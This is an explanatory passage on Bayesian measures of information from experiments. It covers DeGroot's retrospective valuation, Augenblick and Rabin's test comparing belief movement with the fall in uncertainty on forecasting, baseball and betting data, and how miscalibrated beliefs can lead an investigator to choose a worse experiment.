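### Looking back from later beliefs

DeGroot's retrospective information uses later evidence in a similar way. It values an earlier step from belief P₀ to belief P₁ by the investigator's current belief, P_now:

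Σ P_now(x) × log₂ [P₁(x) / P₀(x)]

Suppose the astronomer's first reading is 22, which moves her guess from 10 to 16 Earth masses. She then takes eight more readings:

| Average of the next eight readings | Her final guess | Value of the first step, looking back (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (none yet) | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 22 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 11.2 | −7.6 |

In the second row, the first reading was sound and her prior was in the wrong place. In the third, the first reading was probably a fluke or a mistake that her likelihood did not allow for. One observation can't distinguish these cases, but nine usually can. But even nine can't reveal a constant error. If the instrument always reads 12 Earth masses too high, all nine readings cluster around 22, and the later ones make the first seem more reliable. She needs a second instrument, as the cosmologists had, to detect the error.

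DeGroot also proves that an investigator with a sound model should expect her valuation of a past step to stay the same on average. If she often finds that earlier results were worth less than she thought at the time, she is probably trusting her data too much.

### Movement and uncertainty

Testing this in people is hard when nobody else knows what evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way around this that needs only a record of someone's probabilities over time. If π_t is the probability she gives to an event at time t, and she updates by Bayes' rule from a correct prior and likelihood, then

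E[Σ (π_{t+1} − π_t)²] = E[starting π(1 − π) − final π(1 − π)]

The left side is her expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in her uncertainty. For a single step, this is the earlier result for the Brier score. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_{t+1}), which averages zero because the expected value of her next belief is her present belief. Adding up the steps gives the identity. A version with KL divergence and entropy holds for the same reason.

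The broken test violates both versions:

| | What she expects | Average if the test is a coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared movement | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| Fall in π(1 − π) | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.236 | 0.256 |
| Fall in entropy (bits) | 0.236 | 0.177 |

Her beliefs shift about 50% more than her fall in uncertainty justifies by the squared measure, and 44% more when measured in bits. An observer could detect this excess over many such tests without knowing anything about the apparatus.

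Even one long record of an investigator's beliefs can suggest that those beliefs or the model behind them are wrong. If someone starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes in their belief should add up to 0.25 on average, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Seventeen swings between 30% and 70% are enough to pass that limit.

In the working paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to three sets of data:

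| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting market, during sports events | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% too much. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors could produce the same pattern, but they would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%. The excess movement on Betfair fell to about 1% when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. The baseball algorithm's predictions moved too little, perhaps because it relied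 on past games that no longer matched current ones.

The test is good at detecting overreaction or underreaction to evidence, but poor at detecting a wrong prior. In simulations with 100 records each, it detected moderate overreaction 62% of the time. When people updated correctly from a prior of 60% that should have been 50%, it flagged a problem only 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of 5%. It also can't detect that someone's beliefs would be reasonable only in a different world from the one she lives in, unless the record includes how events turned out.

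*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If scientists do the same, their beliefs will shift too much after weak studies and too little after strong ones, so the observed shifts will understate how much the studies differ in strength.

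### Does the measure reward confident error?

The usual defence of the measure is that any plan has to use the investigator's present beliefs. If she knew that her prior or likelihood was wrong, she would already have changed it. Robust methods also depend on her beliefs, because she has to choose a model for them to start from and decide how far to trust it.

The investigator's errors can lead her to choose the wrong experiment. Suppose two tests are both right 70% of the time, and she judges the first correctly but thinks the second is right 80% of the time. She expects 0.100 bits from the first and 0.236 from the second, so she picks the second. She then overreacts to its result and gains only 0.064 bits on average, less than the 0.100 she would have gained from the first. The more experiments she compares, the more likely she is to choose one she overrates.

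The defence doesn't cover the scoring of finished studies. A funder who rewarded observed belief shifts would pay more on average for the coin toss (0.256 bits) than for the working test it imitates (0.236 bits). Once a study is finished, the funder no longer has to rely on the investigator's initial beliefs, and can wait for replications and value the study by retrospective information.

The defence seems right for planning, provided that the investigator's present beliefs include her doubts about her instruments. Even then, if she chooses experiments one step at a time, she will tend to neglect checks on those instruments. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her test is worthless. Trying it on a sample whose true status she already knows would give her 0.028 bits of information about the test and none about the hypothesis, while another ordinary run would give her 0.216 bits about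 the two together. The measure therefore ranks the ordinary run higher, so she may have to set aside some runs for calibration before she starts.
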